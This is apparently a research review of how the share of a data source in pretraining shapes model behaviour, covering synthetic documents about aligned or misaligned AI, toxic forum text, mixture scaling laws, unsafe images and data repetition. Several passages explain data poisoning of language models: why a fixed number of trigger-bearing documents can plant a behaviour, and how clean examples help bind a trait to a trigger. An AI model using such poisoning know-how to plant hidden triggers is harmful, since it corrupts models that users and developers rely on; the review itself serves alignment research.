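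The 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and then 50 billion in midtraining. The midtraining data included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarise the models with the test format. In the main experiments, synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. For another comparison, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most text about AI, which affected 9.3% of the pretraining data.

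Tice and colleagues also inserted documents late in training. Some models trained on about 500 million tokens of these documents during midtraining only. Others had ordinary midtraining, then trained on another 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The table lists the percentage of misaligned choices, averaged over eight prompt formats.

| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
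|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Web text without most AI content | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Aligned documents after midtraining | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
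| Misaligned documents after midtraining | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 42.6 |

Adding aligned documents throughout training cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions. That is a large effect for 1% of the data, and larger than that of removing text about AI. But the textbook questions only partly test generalisation, because the same model wrote them in the same two-option format. The documents also closely resemble the article questions. When Tice and colleagues instead used stories about virtuous AI characters in midtraining, the results were much worse. They suspect that too many of the tokens in fiction describe plot and scenery, or that lessons from everyday stories don't transfer easily to high-stakes choices.

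Post-training consisted of supervised training on 2.15 million conversations and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The gap between ordinary web text and aligned documents narrowed from 36 points to 22, or to 24 when the models were told to be helpful, honest and harmless. The aligned model worsened slightly, from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attributed this to the safety examples in post-training, which covered toxic and dangerous requests but not deception or power-seeking.

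The aligned documents seem to have reduced capability somewhat. After post-training, the average over seven benchmarks was 49% for the model trained on ordinary web text, 45% for the model with aligned documents throughout, and 47% for the model with aligned documents inserted late. The largest drops were 11 points each, on easy science questions and on physical common sense. The runs weren't repeated with different seeds, so it's unclear how much of this the documents caused.

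Two further tests measured how durable the effect was. Fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of harmless code and multiple-choice data left the rates roughly unchanged. But fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four main models broadly misaligned, and the aligned documents did not consistently prevent this.

### One share and one seed

The comparison has two shares, zero and about 1%, so it establishes the size of an effect but not the shape of a curve. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a second share of the same documents at the same stage. Three curves that pass through the same two measurements show how much this leaves open:

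| Share of aligned documents | Logistic | Hill, n = 1, floor 5% | Hill, n = 4, floor 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 27% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 13% | 31% |
| 1% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2% | 1% | 7% | 5% |

Halving the number of documents would lose little of the benefit if the second column is right, but most of it if the last column is right. One more run at 0.5% would probably show which column is right.

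Late insertion doesn't isolate the effect of the documents' share of the training data, because it also changes when the model sees them. The documents added after midtraining made up half of a short final stage, while the same number of tokens made up only 1% of midtraining. The lower rate in the base model could come from the higher share, the later timing, or both. Comparing the model trained on documents throughout with the one that saw them only in midtraining is cleaner, since the two differ only in the 5 billion synthetic tokens added to pretraining. The base model with those extra tokens did no better (9% against 6% without them), but after post-training it did better (13% against 24%).

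Tice and colleagues also tested checkpoints about every 8.4 billion tokens during midtraining. Most models reached their final rates early, which suggests that fewer documents might be enough. But the learning rate was changing at the same time, and the models were still getting used to multiple-choice questions. And the model given misaligned documents throughout became much less misaligned in the first part of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents hadn't changed. The researchers have no clear explanation for this.

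Each condition has only one training run, so the error bars of up to 2 points reflect differences between prompt formats and don't include τ. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of at least τ√2. For the drop from 45% to 9% to be less than two standard errors, τ would have to exceed 12 points, which seems unlikely. The rise from 45% to 51% with misaligned documents is much weaker evidence, because it would be less than two standard errors if τ were just over 2 points. The same is true of the difference between 9% and 6%.

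### Toxic text and the stage of measurement

The base model trained with misaligned documents throughout made more misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text, but after post-training it made fewer, 27% against 35%. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found the same reversal with toxic language in a sweep of six shares of toxic data.

They trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a mix of C4, a cleaned web corpus, and posts from the forum 4chan, which made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so the total training data grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens as the 4chan share rose. They trained each mixture with two random seeds. An automatic rater then scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100.

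With 10% forum text, the base model's score on the ToxiGen prompts rose from 41.4 to 49.5. Loss on ordinary web text barely changed, from 2.60 to 2.62, so a sweep that used this loss would have shown almost none of the change in behaviour.

The results reversed when Li and colleagues steered the models. Their method shifts some of a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. With weak steering, the model trained on clean text scored 36.3, and the one trained with 10% forum text scored 16.3. Strong steering lowered the scores to 19.8 and 2.6 but raised loss to 2.88 and 3.23. Above 10% forum text, the steered models' toxicity rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's.

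Li and colleagues think that a model with few examples of toxic language represents it in directions that overlap with other concepts, and that more examples give toxicity a more distinct direction, which makes it easier to suppress without affecting those other concepts. Simple classifiers trained on the activations did detect toxic text slightly more accurately in the model with 25% forum text.

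Ordinary post-training showed a similar pattern, clearly for DPO and faintly for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The first three result columns are toxicity scores, and RTP stands for Real Toxicity Prompts, a second set of prompts:

| Forum text in pretraining | SFT, ToxiGen | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RTP | Base model accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 29.7 | 31.2% |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 19.9 | 31.5% |
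| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 32.1% |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 13.2 | 32.4% |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 32.8% |

The best share of forum text in these mixtures depends on the stage at which the developer measures behaviour. The base model is least toxic with no forum text, but the best share is 10% after steering and 10% or 15% after DPO, depending on the prompts. For a model that people will use as an assistant, a sweep should give each proxy at least a short version of post-training before measuring its behaviour.

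The evidence for resistance to attacks is weaker. Li and colleagues ran 200 adversarial prompts against strongly steered models, and the attacks succeeded 46% of the time with clean pretraining and 38.5% with 10% forum text. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

These findings also come from small models and concern a style of language that is easy to recognise. Tice and colleagues found no such reversal when they added misaligned documents late, and those models remained more misaligned than the baseline after post-training. It would be rash to add misaligned documents to a pretraining corpus based on these results.

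### From mixtures to benchmark scores and behaviour

Researchers who want to predict test scores from a mixture mostly use loss as a proxy. *Domain2Vec* (2025) aims for good benchmark performance but chooses the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on Pile-CC, as RegMix does. The resulting model performed about as well as DoReMi's, with 0.26% of the computation.

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) fits a function that predicts losses from the mixture and the model size, then adds a second function that predicts benchmark accuracy from those losses. The second function takes little compute to fit, because every checkpoint of a training run provides another pair of loss and accuracy measurements, but an accurate fit requires more than 200 validation sets. The developer then gives each benchmark a weight and searches for the mixture with the highest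 predicted weighted total.

The link between loss and accuracy can be fairly reliable. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) found that in multilingual mixtures, lower loss in a language consistently went with higher accuracy on tests in that language, and a simple transformed line fit the relationship well. Developers have also used the approach for large models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models, four of which trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The developers chose the data mix by its predicted benchmark scores at full scale rather than its measured scores in small trial runs, and ended up with mostly web text.

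Trade-offs between skills in small models may not hold in larger ones. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found that many benchmark scores were negatively correlated across data mixtures in models with 240 million parameters, so a mixture that helped with one skill often hurt another. At 1 billion parameters, the correlations were more positive, especially among science tests.

No published law appears to predict a behavioural propensity from a pretraining mixture. Li and colleagues measured a response at several shares but did not fit a formula to it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a similar design in an artificial setting with fully controlled training data. The researchers pretrained four small models with 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of one variant of the data, trained them further on the other variant, and measured how widely misalignment spread from a single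 task. Misalignment spread further at higher pretraining shares when that task was hard, but the share made little difference when it was easy. These results are a weak basis for a general formula because they cover only four shares and the trend depends on the task.

The two-stage method could be adapted if some loss tracked the propensity closely. One candidate is the difference in log-probability between the two options, which would also suit FastMix. This difference changes gradually even when the model's choice stays the same, so it provides more information from a small proxy model than a count of choices does. A developer would still have to check, on post-trained models, that changes in this difference correspond to changes in the assistant's behaviour.

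## Predicting the effect of shares below one percent

A fitted curve is most reliable at the shares the runs covered, and most published sweeps covered large ones. In the two-domain runs behind the exponential law, Ye and colleagues gave code between 25% and 75% of the tokens. Their three-domain grid included mixtures that left out a domain, but the smallest nonzero share was 12.5%. The likely shares for an alignment corpus all fall between zero and 12.5%, close to zero.

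### Two laws near zero

Suppose the other domains keep their ratios to each other, so that only the share h of the small domain varies. The exponential law for the loss on that domain then becomes c + k · exp(t·h), with t negative. When h is close to zero, exp(t·h) is almost equal to 1 + t·h, so

L(h) ≈ (c + k) + k·t·h.

A model trained on none of the domain has a loss of c + k. As the share rises from zero, the loss falls almost linearly with a finite slope of k·t, so a tiny share lowers it only slightly.

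BiMix, the law of Ge and colleagues, behaves very differently. For a fixed number of training steps it reduces to

L(h) = K / h^α,

where K collects the other constants. Every tenfold cut in the share multiplies the predicted loss by 10^α, so the loss grows without bound as the share approaches zero.

The two laws can still look the same in an ordinary sweep. For example, with invented constants, the exponential curve 2.045 + 0.695 · exp(−4.23h) and the power law 1.986 / h^0.1 agree when the share h is 10%, 30% or 50%.

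| Share of the domain | Loss, exponential law | Loss, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.128 | 2.128 |
| 30% | 2.240 | 2.240 |
| 10% | 2.500 | 2.500 |
| 5% | 2.607 | 2.680 |
| 1% | 2.711 | 3.147 |
| 0.1% | 2.737 | 3.962 |
| 0% | 2.740 | infinite |

Between 10% and 50%, the curves never differ by more than 0.013, well within the average error of 0.037 that Ye and colleagues report for code. At 0.1% they differ by 1.2. Doubling the share from 0.1% to 0.2% lowers the loss by 0.003 on the exponential curve and by 0.27 on the power law, about 90 times as much.

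Ye and colleagues rejected the power law because a model's loss on a domain it has never trained on stays moderate, thanks to what it learns from other text. They are right about a share of exactly zero, but their objection doesn't rule out the power law at 0.1%. A model that gives every token in a vocabulary of 50,277 the same probability has a loss of 10.8. The power law in the example exceeds that only at shares below about four millionths of a percent, and the loss of 3.96 it predicts at 0.1% is possible.

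Ge and colleagues fit BiMix to shares from 0.07% to 73%, but that range pools all the domains, and each domain took at most six different values. They say the law may not hold under extreme conditions. BiMix also predicts an infinite loss when the share is zero, so it can't use the control run with no alignment data, which is the most important run in an alignment sweep. Adding a small constant to the share would fix this, but the developer could only estimate that constant from runs with shares close to zero.

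The additive law of Shukor and colleagues lies between the two. It raises each share to a power γ, and if γ is below 1, the predicted loss at a share of zero is finite but the curve is infinitely steep there. With γ = 0.5, the term for a share of 0.1% is a tenth as large as the term for 10%, although the share is only a hundredth of the size. So the choice of formula determines whether the first few documents are predicted to matter most, and runs at shares of 10% and above can't distinguish between the formulas.

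### Changes in general loss and noise between runs

A developer will also want to know whether a small alignment share makes the model worse at ordinary text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) give a rough idea of the size of this effect in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained 410-million-parameter models on a mix of educational web pages and synthetic biographies, and a 30% share of biographies raised the loss on web text by 0.05. If the increase were proportional to the share, a 0.1% share would raise the loss by about 0.00017.

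A loss difference of 0.00017 is far too small to detect in a typical sweep. If the standard deviation of loss between seeds, σ, were 0.002, a developer would need over 1,100 runs at each of the two shares for that difference to equal two standard errors. If σ were ten times smaller, about a dozen runs at each share would be enough. The actual σ depends on the model and the validation text.

Failing to detect a change in general loss is somewhat reassuring, since an increase of 0.00017 would hardly matter. But it doesn't rule out damage to a particular skill, such as the drop in benchmark scores that Tice and colleagues saw at about 1%. General loss also can't help to choose between shares of 0.1% and 0.5%.

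### A threshold in learning facts

All the formulas so far assume that the response changes smoothly with the share, but Gu and colleagues found a case where it doesn't, using biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and its sentences are reordered and reworded every time it appears in training. To test a model, the researchers give it the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "birthplace is", and check whether it completes the fact exactly.

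They trained 70-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies making up between 10% and 45% of the data. They used three random seeds for each share.

| Share of biographies | Facts recalled, average | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 15% and 20% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 25% | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 30% | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 35% | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| 45% | 58.1% | 3.1 |

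Random guessing would give 0.44% accuracy, so the models learned essentially nothing at shares up to 20%, even though they made about 100 passes through the biographies at a 10% share. Models with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies stayed near zero accuracy up to a 30% share, then jumped to 80% accuracy at a 40% share.

When the researchers extended the 70-million-parameter run at a 20% share to 512 billion tokens, recall stayed near zero even though each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. They also fitted a power law and an exponential to the number of steps needed to reach 40% recall, using only shares of 30% and above. At 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as the power law predicted and more than twice as many as the exponential predicted. Extrapolating from 10% to 0.1% would go much further beyond the fitted range.

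The validation loss on the biographies showed the same jump, so a continuous measure would not have avoided the problem. The last section suggested measuring the difference in log-probability between the aligned and the misaligned option, which may therefore also show no effect below such a threshold.

### The capacity argument

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by treating the model as having limited room for information. In their account, training fills that room like a knapsack, starting with whatever lowers the total loss most per unit of space.

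Suppose, with invented numbers, that one more unit of capacity would lower the loss on web text by 0.002 if the model used it for web text, or the loss on biographies by 0.008 if the model used it for biographies. With a 10% share of biographies, using the unit for web text lowers the total loss by 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0018, and using it for biographies lowers the total loss by only 0.1 × 0.008 = 0.0008, so the model uses it for web text. At a 20% share the two uses are equal, and above that using the unit for biographies lowers the total loss more. Because every biography appears equally often, they all become worth learning at the same share, and recall rises sharply there.

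In general, let r be the share of the biographies, p the frequency of each fact within them, and M the model's capacity. If the loss on web text follows the usual scaling law C + A/M^α, one more unit of capacity lowers it by αA/M^(α+1). Learning the facts pays off when

r · p > (1 − r) · αA / M^(α+1).

For small r, the threshold is therefore roughly proportional to 1/(p · M^(α+1)). It falls as the model grows, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text and gains less from learning others. In the example, if a larger model gained only 0.0005 per unit from web text, the threshold would drop from 20% to about 6%.

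The researchers tested this with 10,000 biographies that appeared at very unequal rates and together made up 1% of the training data. Models learned the frequent ones. The lowest frequency at which a model recalled 80% of the facts fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 1.15. The theory predicted 1.28, based on the measured scaling of web loss. If the trend holds over a wide enough range, a model with 100 times as many parameters can learn a fact that appears about 200 times less often. A 70-million-parameter proxy that shows no effect at 0.1% would then be very weak evidence about a 7-billion-parameter target.

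When the share is fixed, removing documents can increase the total amount learned, because each remaining document appears more often. At a 20% share, a 410-million-parameter model recalled 0.4% of the facts after training on all 1.28 million biographies. With only half of the biographies, it recalled 37% of the facts in the full set. With 62.5% of them, it recalled only 1.2%.

These findings may apply less to alignment data, because the biographies are close to a worst case. Each contains facts that appear nowhere else and that no other fact helps to predict. Gu and colleagues expect less visible jumps in real datasets, which mix easy and hard material. Documents about well-behaved AI systems mostly repeat one pattern in many settings, so the frequency of that pattern is close to the whole alignment corpus's share of the training data.

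Another of their experiments supports this reading. They added examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers to a collection of mathematical web pages, making up less than 0.02% of its tokens. When that collection was half of the training mixture, the examples were less than 0.01% of the data, but a 70-million-parameter model still reached 60% accuracy on new lists. Accuracy also jumped at a critical share, but learning a simple procedure evidently requires a much smaller share than learning hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts. Tice and colleagues' result at about 1% suggests that any threshold for their documents and model size is lower than that.

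### Unsafe images and unsafe outputs

The most careful dose-response experiment with shares near 1% studied how harmful data affects image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter text-to-image model on seven versions of a dataset of 7.94 million synthetic images. An automatic classifier had labelled 96,000 images, or 1.21%, as unsafe, mostly for weapons, nudity, violence or sexual content. Each model generated 10,000 images, 9,000 from prompts written to elicit unsafe content, and the classifier judged the results.

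| Training set | Number of images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images removed | 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| Unmodified | 7.94 million | 1.21% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| Unsafe images duplicated | 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| Unsafe images duplicated further | 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| Random subset | 1 million | 1.21% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
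| Small random subset | 100,000 | 1.21% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| All unsafe images in a small set | 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

In the first four rows, unsafe outputs rise with the share and then level off. Raising the share from 0 to 1.21% adds 4 percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% adds less than 1. Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates but a similar pattern.

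The effect appeared only on the adversarial prompts. On 1,000 harmless prompts, about 1% of the outputs were unsafe regardless of the training set, so a developer who tested only ordinary use would have missed the effect.

Most of the unsafe outputs also remained after the unsafe images were removed. When the researchers discarded every image that any of the four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of outputs were still unsafe, so the model can apparently combine harmless elements into unsafe pictures. A model trained on real photographs that had passed the main classifier produced 23.1% unsafe outputs. Model size made little difference. A model three times as large produced 16.3% unsafe outputs when trained on no unsafe images and 19.7% when 1.21% of its training images were unsafe.

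Friedrich and colleagues fitted a Hill function to the seven results. The curve starts at 16.6%, approaches 27.2% and reaches half its effect at a share of 1.2%. It fits much better than a straight line (R² of 0.94 against 0.70), but the seven models cover only four shares, only one of which is between 0% and 5%. At that share, the curve passes through about 21.9%, higher than the 20.6% for the full dataset, because the results from the smaller datasets pull it up.

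A later run at 0.6% is a modest test of the curve. The curve predicts a rise of 3.3 points over the clean dataset, while a straight line between the clean and the unmodified dataset predicts 2.2. The measured rise was 2.7 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.85, which is too large to tell which prediction is right. The curve clearly levels off above 1%, but its shape below 1% is still uncertain.

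Training noise was larger than in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. With five training seeds for each of two datasets, the average rate ranged from 14.5% to 19.3% without unsafe images and from 21.6% to 22.0% with 1.21% unsafe images. These ranges don't overlap, so the effect of the first 1.21% looks real. In a separate retraining, the results from two seeds differed by at most 0.4 points, so the size of the spread is somewhat uncertain.

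### Share against count in the image experiment

Two comparisons in the table separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from the effect of their number. The unmodified dataset has the same share as the random subset of 1 million but eight times as many unsafe images, and their rates (20.6% and 21.5%) are not significantly different. The dataset in the last row has the same 96,000 unsafe images as the unmodified dataset, but at a share of 9.6% instead of 1.21%, and its rate is 26.2% instead of 20.6%. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the rate depends on the share of unsafe images rather than their number, except in very small datasets. The model trained on 100,000 images did worse than its share would suggest, perhaps because the images were less varied.

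But "count" here means the number of different images in the dataset. Every model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 images, or 25.6 million images counting repeats, so images in smaller datasets were repeated more often. The model trained on an unsafe image about 310,000 times with either the unmodified dataset or the random subset, and about 2.5 million times in the last row. The comparisons therefore show that the number of different unsafe images hardly matters, but they can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number of times the model trains on an unsafe image. In a language model, that number of times corresponds to the token count hT.

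The researchers acknowledge this and, to address it, trained the 0.6% model for 200,000 steps. This doubled the number of unsafe images it trained on to about 310,000, the same as for the unmodified dataset at 100,000 steps. Its rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, while the model with twice the share had a rate of 20.0% on the same prompts.

This favours the share, though not decisively. The gap between 18.8% and 20.0% is only about 1.4 standard errors, although all eight later checkpoints of the long run stayed between 18.0% and 18.9%. There was only one seed, and no clean model was trained for 200,000 steps. In one of the two clean runs, the unsafe rate was still falling near 100,000 steps. If it would have fallen another point with longer training, the doubled exposure did have an effect, but it can't be detected without a clean run of the same length.

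### Why some effects depend on the share and others on the count

Experiments on language models give mixed evidence on whether the effect of a type of data depends on its share of the mixture or its absolute amount. Gu and colleagues trained three 70-million-parameter models, each on 12.8 billion biography tokens, with biographies making up 20%, 40% and 80% of the mixture. The models recalled 0.5%, 40% and 87% of the facts, respectively. By contrast, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents can be enough to affect language models of several sizes.

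Both kinds of result can be right, because they concern different tasks. A model learns how often each continuation follows a given context. If a rare trigger phrase appears in poisoned documents and practically nowhere else in the corpus, the bad continuation follows it practically 100% of the time, whether there are a million other documents or a billion. Adding clean data doesn't change that frequency, so whether the model learns the pairing depends on how many times it sees it.

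Many prompts that could lead to an unsafe image, such as a violent one, also resemble captions of harmless images, and the model learns the rough proportion of unsafe to harmless images. Adding harmless images lowers that proportion. The biographies instead compete with other text for the model's capacity, so the amount of other text matters there too.

The measured outcomes also differ. A test for a planted trigger uses the exact context in which no other training data counteracts the planted documents. Friedrich and colleagues averaged over thousands of varied prompts, most of which match no single training example.

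Alignment documents probably lie between these extremes, competing mainly with other text about how AI systems behave and hardly at all with recipes or football reports. If so, the relevant share is the fraction of text about AI that shows good behaviour. Adding a billion tokens of football reports would lower the alignment documents' share of the mixture but barely change this fraction, whereas adding a few million tokens of stories about treacherous robots could change it a lot. Tice and colleagues found that removing most AI text also lowers misaligned choices, which fits this view, but no experiment described here has tested it directly.

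The best share can also change with the length of the run. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes models trained with 0 to 10% of a music corpus. In runs of less than 30 billion tokens, the highest share gave the lowest loss on music text, but by 200 billion tokens the best shares were 2 to 5%. These shares amount to up to 3 billion music tokens in the short runs and 4 to 10 billion in the long ones. Neither the best share nor the best token count stayed constant, because long runs repeated the music corpus until the models overfitted.

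Dilution doesn't always weaken an effect, either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned models on poisoned examples that all contained a trigger and had little effect by themselves. When the researchers added clean examples of the same kind without the trigger, the models learned to show the unwanted trait when the trigger was present. The clean examples apparently helped the models connect the trait with the trigger. These fine-tuning experiments used large shares of poisoned data, so they don't establish how much alignment data to put in pretraining, but they do show that the effect of a given amount of data can depend on the data mixed with it.

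### What a sweep needs for a claim about 0.1%

A developer who wants to claim that a 0.1% share of alignment data is enough, or too little, has to train models at shares around 0.1%. Evenly spaced shares put too many runs at the top of the range. Ye and colleagues built the candidate mixtures for their larger experiment by repeatedly halving each domain's share, and the same approach suits an alignment corpus. Starting from 2%, six halvings give shares of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125%, and about 0.06% and 0.03%. The developer also trains a control with no alignment data.

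To separate the share from the token count, the developer also needs the second token budget described earlier, with its own controls:

| Token budget | Alignment share | Alignment tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 0% | 0 |
| 50 billion | 0.1% | 50 million |
| 50 billion | 0.2% | 100 million |
| 100 billion | 0% | 0 |
| 100 billion | 0.1% | 100 million |
| 100 billion | 0.2% | 200 million |

If the effect depends on the share of alignment data, a 0.1% share should produce the same change from the control at both training budgets. If it depends on the number of alignment tokens, 0.2% of the short run should produce the same change as 0.1% of the long run. An alignment corpus of 400 million tokens is large enough for every run to use each document at most once, so repetition won't affect the comparison. The shares have to be in the range where the effect changes steeply with the amount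 of alignment data, because on a plateau all four runs with alignment data would give similar results. The rest of the mixture, including any other text about AI, must stay in the same relative proportions.

Such a table needs enough repeated runs to separate an effect from noise. Suppose the rate of misaligned choices has a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, and the developer makes three runs of each row, 18 in all. Comparing the effect of 0.1% at the two budgets involves four averages, so the standard error is 2 × 3/√3, or about 3.5 points. Only a gap of about 7 points, or two standard errors, would be clearly distinguishable from noise. Gu and colleagues saw a spread of about 3 points between seeds above their threshold and none below it, so a developer should measure the noise at a share where the response is changing. Measuring it only in the control runs may underestimate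 it.

The proxy model also has to be large enough. An effect at 0.1% in a proxy is direct evidence that so small a share can work. If the proxy shows no effect, the share may be too small for any model, or only for a model of that size. To find out which, the developer has to repeat at least the control and one or two small shares with a larger model and check whether the effect appears at a lower share. The test prompts should include situations likely to elicit misbehavior, because the difference may appear only in those situations, as with the image generators.

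## How often a small corpus can be repeated

The 400-million-token corpus is large enough for a small experiment to avoid repeating documents, but a long training run would have to repeat them. Once a run has used every document, the developer can raise the corpus's share only by repeating it. For a fixed token budget T and corpus size n, doubling the share h doubles the number of passes, hT/n. The best share therefore depends on how much the tenth or twenty-fifth pass helps, and on when further passes start to do harm.

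### The falling value of each pass

Most estimates go back to Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues' *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens of web text, and varied how much of that text was repeated. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion. Scores on 19 language tasks didn't drop significantly until after about four passes.

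To describe what happens beyond that, they assume that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before it. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximate with

D′ = n + n · R* · (1 − exp(−(P − 1)/R*)).

Here P is the number of passes and D′ is the effective data, the amount of new text that would be equally useful. D′ replaces the token count in an ordinary scaling law for loss. The constant R* sets how quickly additional passes lose value. After R* repeats, another pass is worth about 37% as much as the first. A fit to 182 runs gave R* = 15.4.

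For the 400-million-token corpus, the formula gives these values:

| Use of the corpus | Passes | Tokens processed | Effective data | Value compared with new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of a 100-billion-token midtraining stage | 2.5 | 1 billion | 0.97 billion | 97% |
| 3% of the same stage | 7.5 | 3 billion | 2.52 billion | 84% |
| 1% of a trillion-token run | 25 | 10 billion | 5.26 billion | 53% |
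| 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining | nearly 150 | 59 billion | 6.55 billion | 11% |

The 25th pass adds only 22% as much as the first. The corpus can't be worth more than 16.4 times its own size, or about 6.6 billion tokens, however long the run is.

The last row is probably too optimistic. In the formula, the benefit of repetition levels off but never falls, whereas some of the real models got worse. With 44 passes, for example, the loss began to rise partway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula without the outliers they had identified, because it can't represent harm from repetition.

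They also always repeated the entire training set, while an alignment corpus is a small part of a run whose other text is mostly new. They cite one experiment on that situation, in which Hernandez and colleagues (2022) made a model significantly worse by repeating just 0.1% of its training data 100 times.

### A scarce source in a large mixture

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Sedova, Seto and colleagues studied this situation at Apple with more than 2,000 training runs. They mixed a scarce source with English web text that never repeated. The scarce sources included German, French and Swahili text, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers, and most collections had between 10 million and 1 billion tokens. The models had 101 to 805 million parameters. For each collection, they tried many shares to find the one with the lowest loss on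 held-out text from the scarce source.

The best number of passes increased with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20. When two scarce sources shared a run, the best number reached about 30 for the smallest collections. These experiments resemble the alignment case more closely than most mixture research does, because some of the best shares were small, such as 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter model and 50 million German tokens.

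The exact number of passes didn't matter much. In the runs with two scarce sources, a wide range of numbers did at least as well as the best number would have done with 10% less compute.

Sedova and colleagues also fitted a law to the loss on the scarce source:

L = E + A / D_eff^α + γh, with D_eff = (1 − h)T + τ · D′.

D′ is the effective data from the formula above, with R* refitted. τ is the number of web text tokens that one token from the scarce source is worth, and γh is a penalty that grows with the share. E, A and α are the usual constants of a scaling law. A version for several model sizes adds a capacity term and multiplies the data term by a power of the model size, so a shortage of data raises the loss more for a large model.

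They fitted the law to the first half of each run and used it to predict the second half. The weighted R², where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for German, 0.88 for mathematics, 0.80 for Wikipedia and scientific papers, and 0.71 for web pages filtered by quality. In the median case, the best share would have needed 26% fewer tokens to reach the same loss as the share the law predicted to be best. It would have needed 88% fewer than the share predicted by a version of Shukor and colleagues' law, which counts repeated text as new.

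Predictions for larger models were less reliable. When the researchers fitted the law to smaller models and applied it to the largest, the median waste was 24% for mathematics and 58% for German.

### Four passes or twenty

Sedova and colleagues contrast their 15 to 20 passes with the common rule of thumb of no more than four. They attribute the difference to the web text, which adds new material to every batch and makes it harder for the model to memorise the scarce source. In their law, the term (1 − h)T keeps growing after D′ has levelled off.

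But the two numbers also measure different things. Repeated text is nearly as good as new text for roughly four passes. When no new text is available, the loss on the scarce source is lowest at fifteen to twenty passes. The second number is more relevant to a developer whose corpus can't grow. Muennighoff and colleagues also saw worthwhile gains up to about 16 passes with only repeated data, so the two groups disagree less about this case than the gap between four and fifteen suggests.

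Sedova and colleagues got the higher number, 20 passes, with a learning rate that stayed constant after a short warm-up, whereas most large runs lower it towards the end. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that repetition began to do harm after fewer passes when the learning rate started to fall earlier. So 20 passes may be too many for midtraining, where the learning rate usually falls throughout.

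In the same experiments, domains with a lower validation loss generally tolerated more passes. Synthetic alignment documents are often easy to predict, so they might tolerate more passes, but the experiments did not include such documents.

### Matching the passes in a small run

Repetition also distorts the sweep. Zhou and colleagues showed this with models of 30, 124, 345, 757 and 1,170 million parameters. They mixed web text with either WikiText (117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles) or PubMed (120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts). The target runs used about 3.8 billion tokens, and they defined the best mixture as the one with the lowest loss on held-out WikiText or PubMed.

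They first ran sweeps with smaller token budgets and the whole corpus. They then repeated the sweeps with a smaller corpus. If a developer cuts both the corpus and the budget by a factor S, the number of passes at a given share stays the same:

h · (T/S) / (n/S) = hT/n.

For the 1.17-billion-parameter model and WikiText, the best shares were:

| Tokens per run | Best WikiText share, whole corpus | Passes at that share | Best WikiText share, corpus cut to match |
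|---|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 | 5% |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 | 5% |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 | 15% |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 | 15% |
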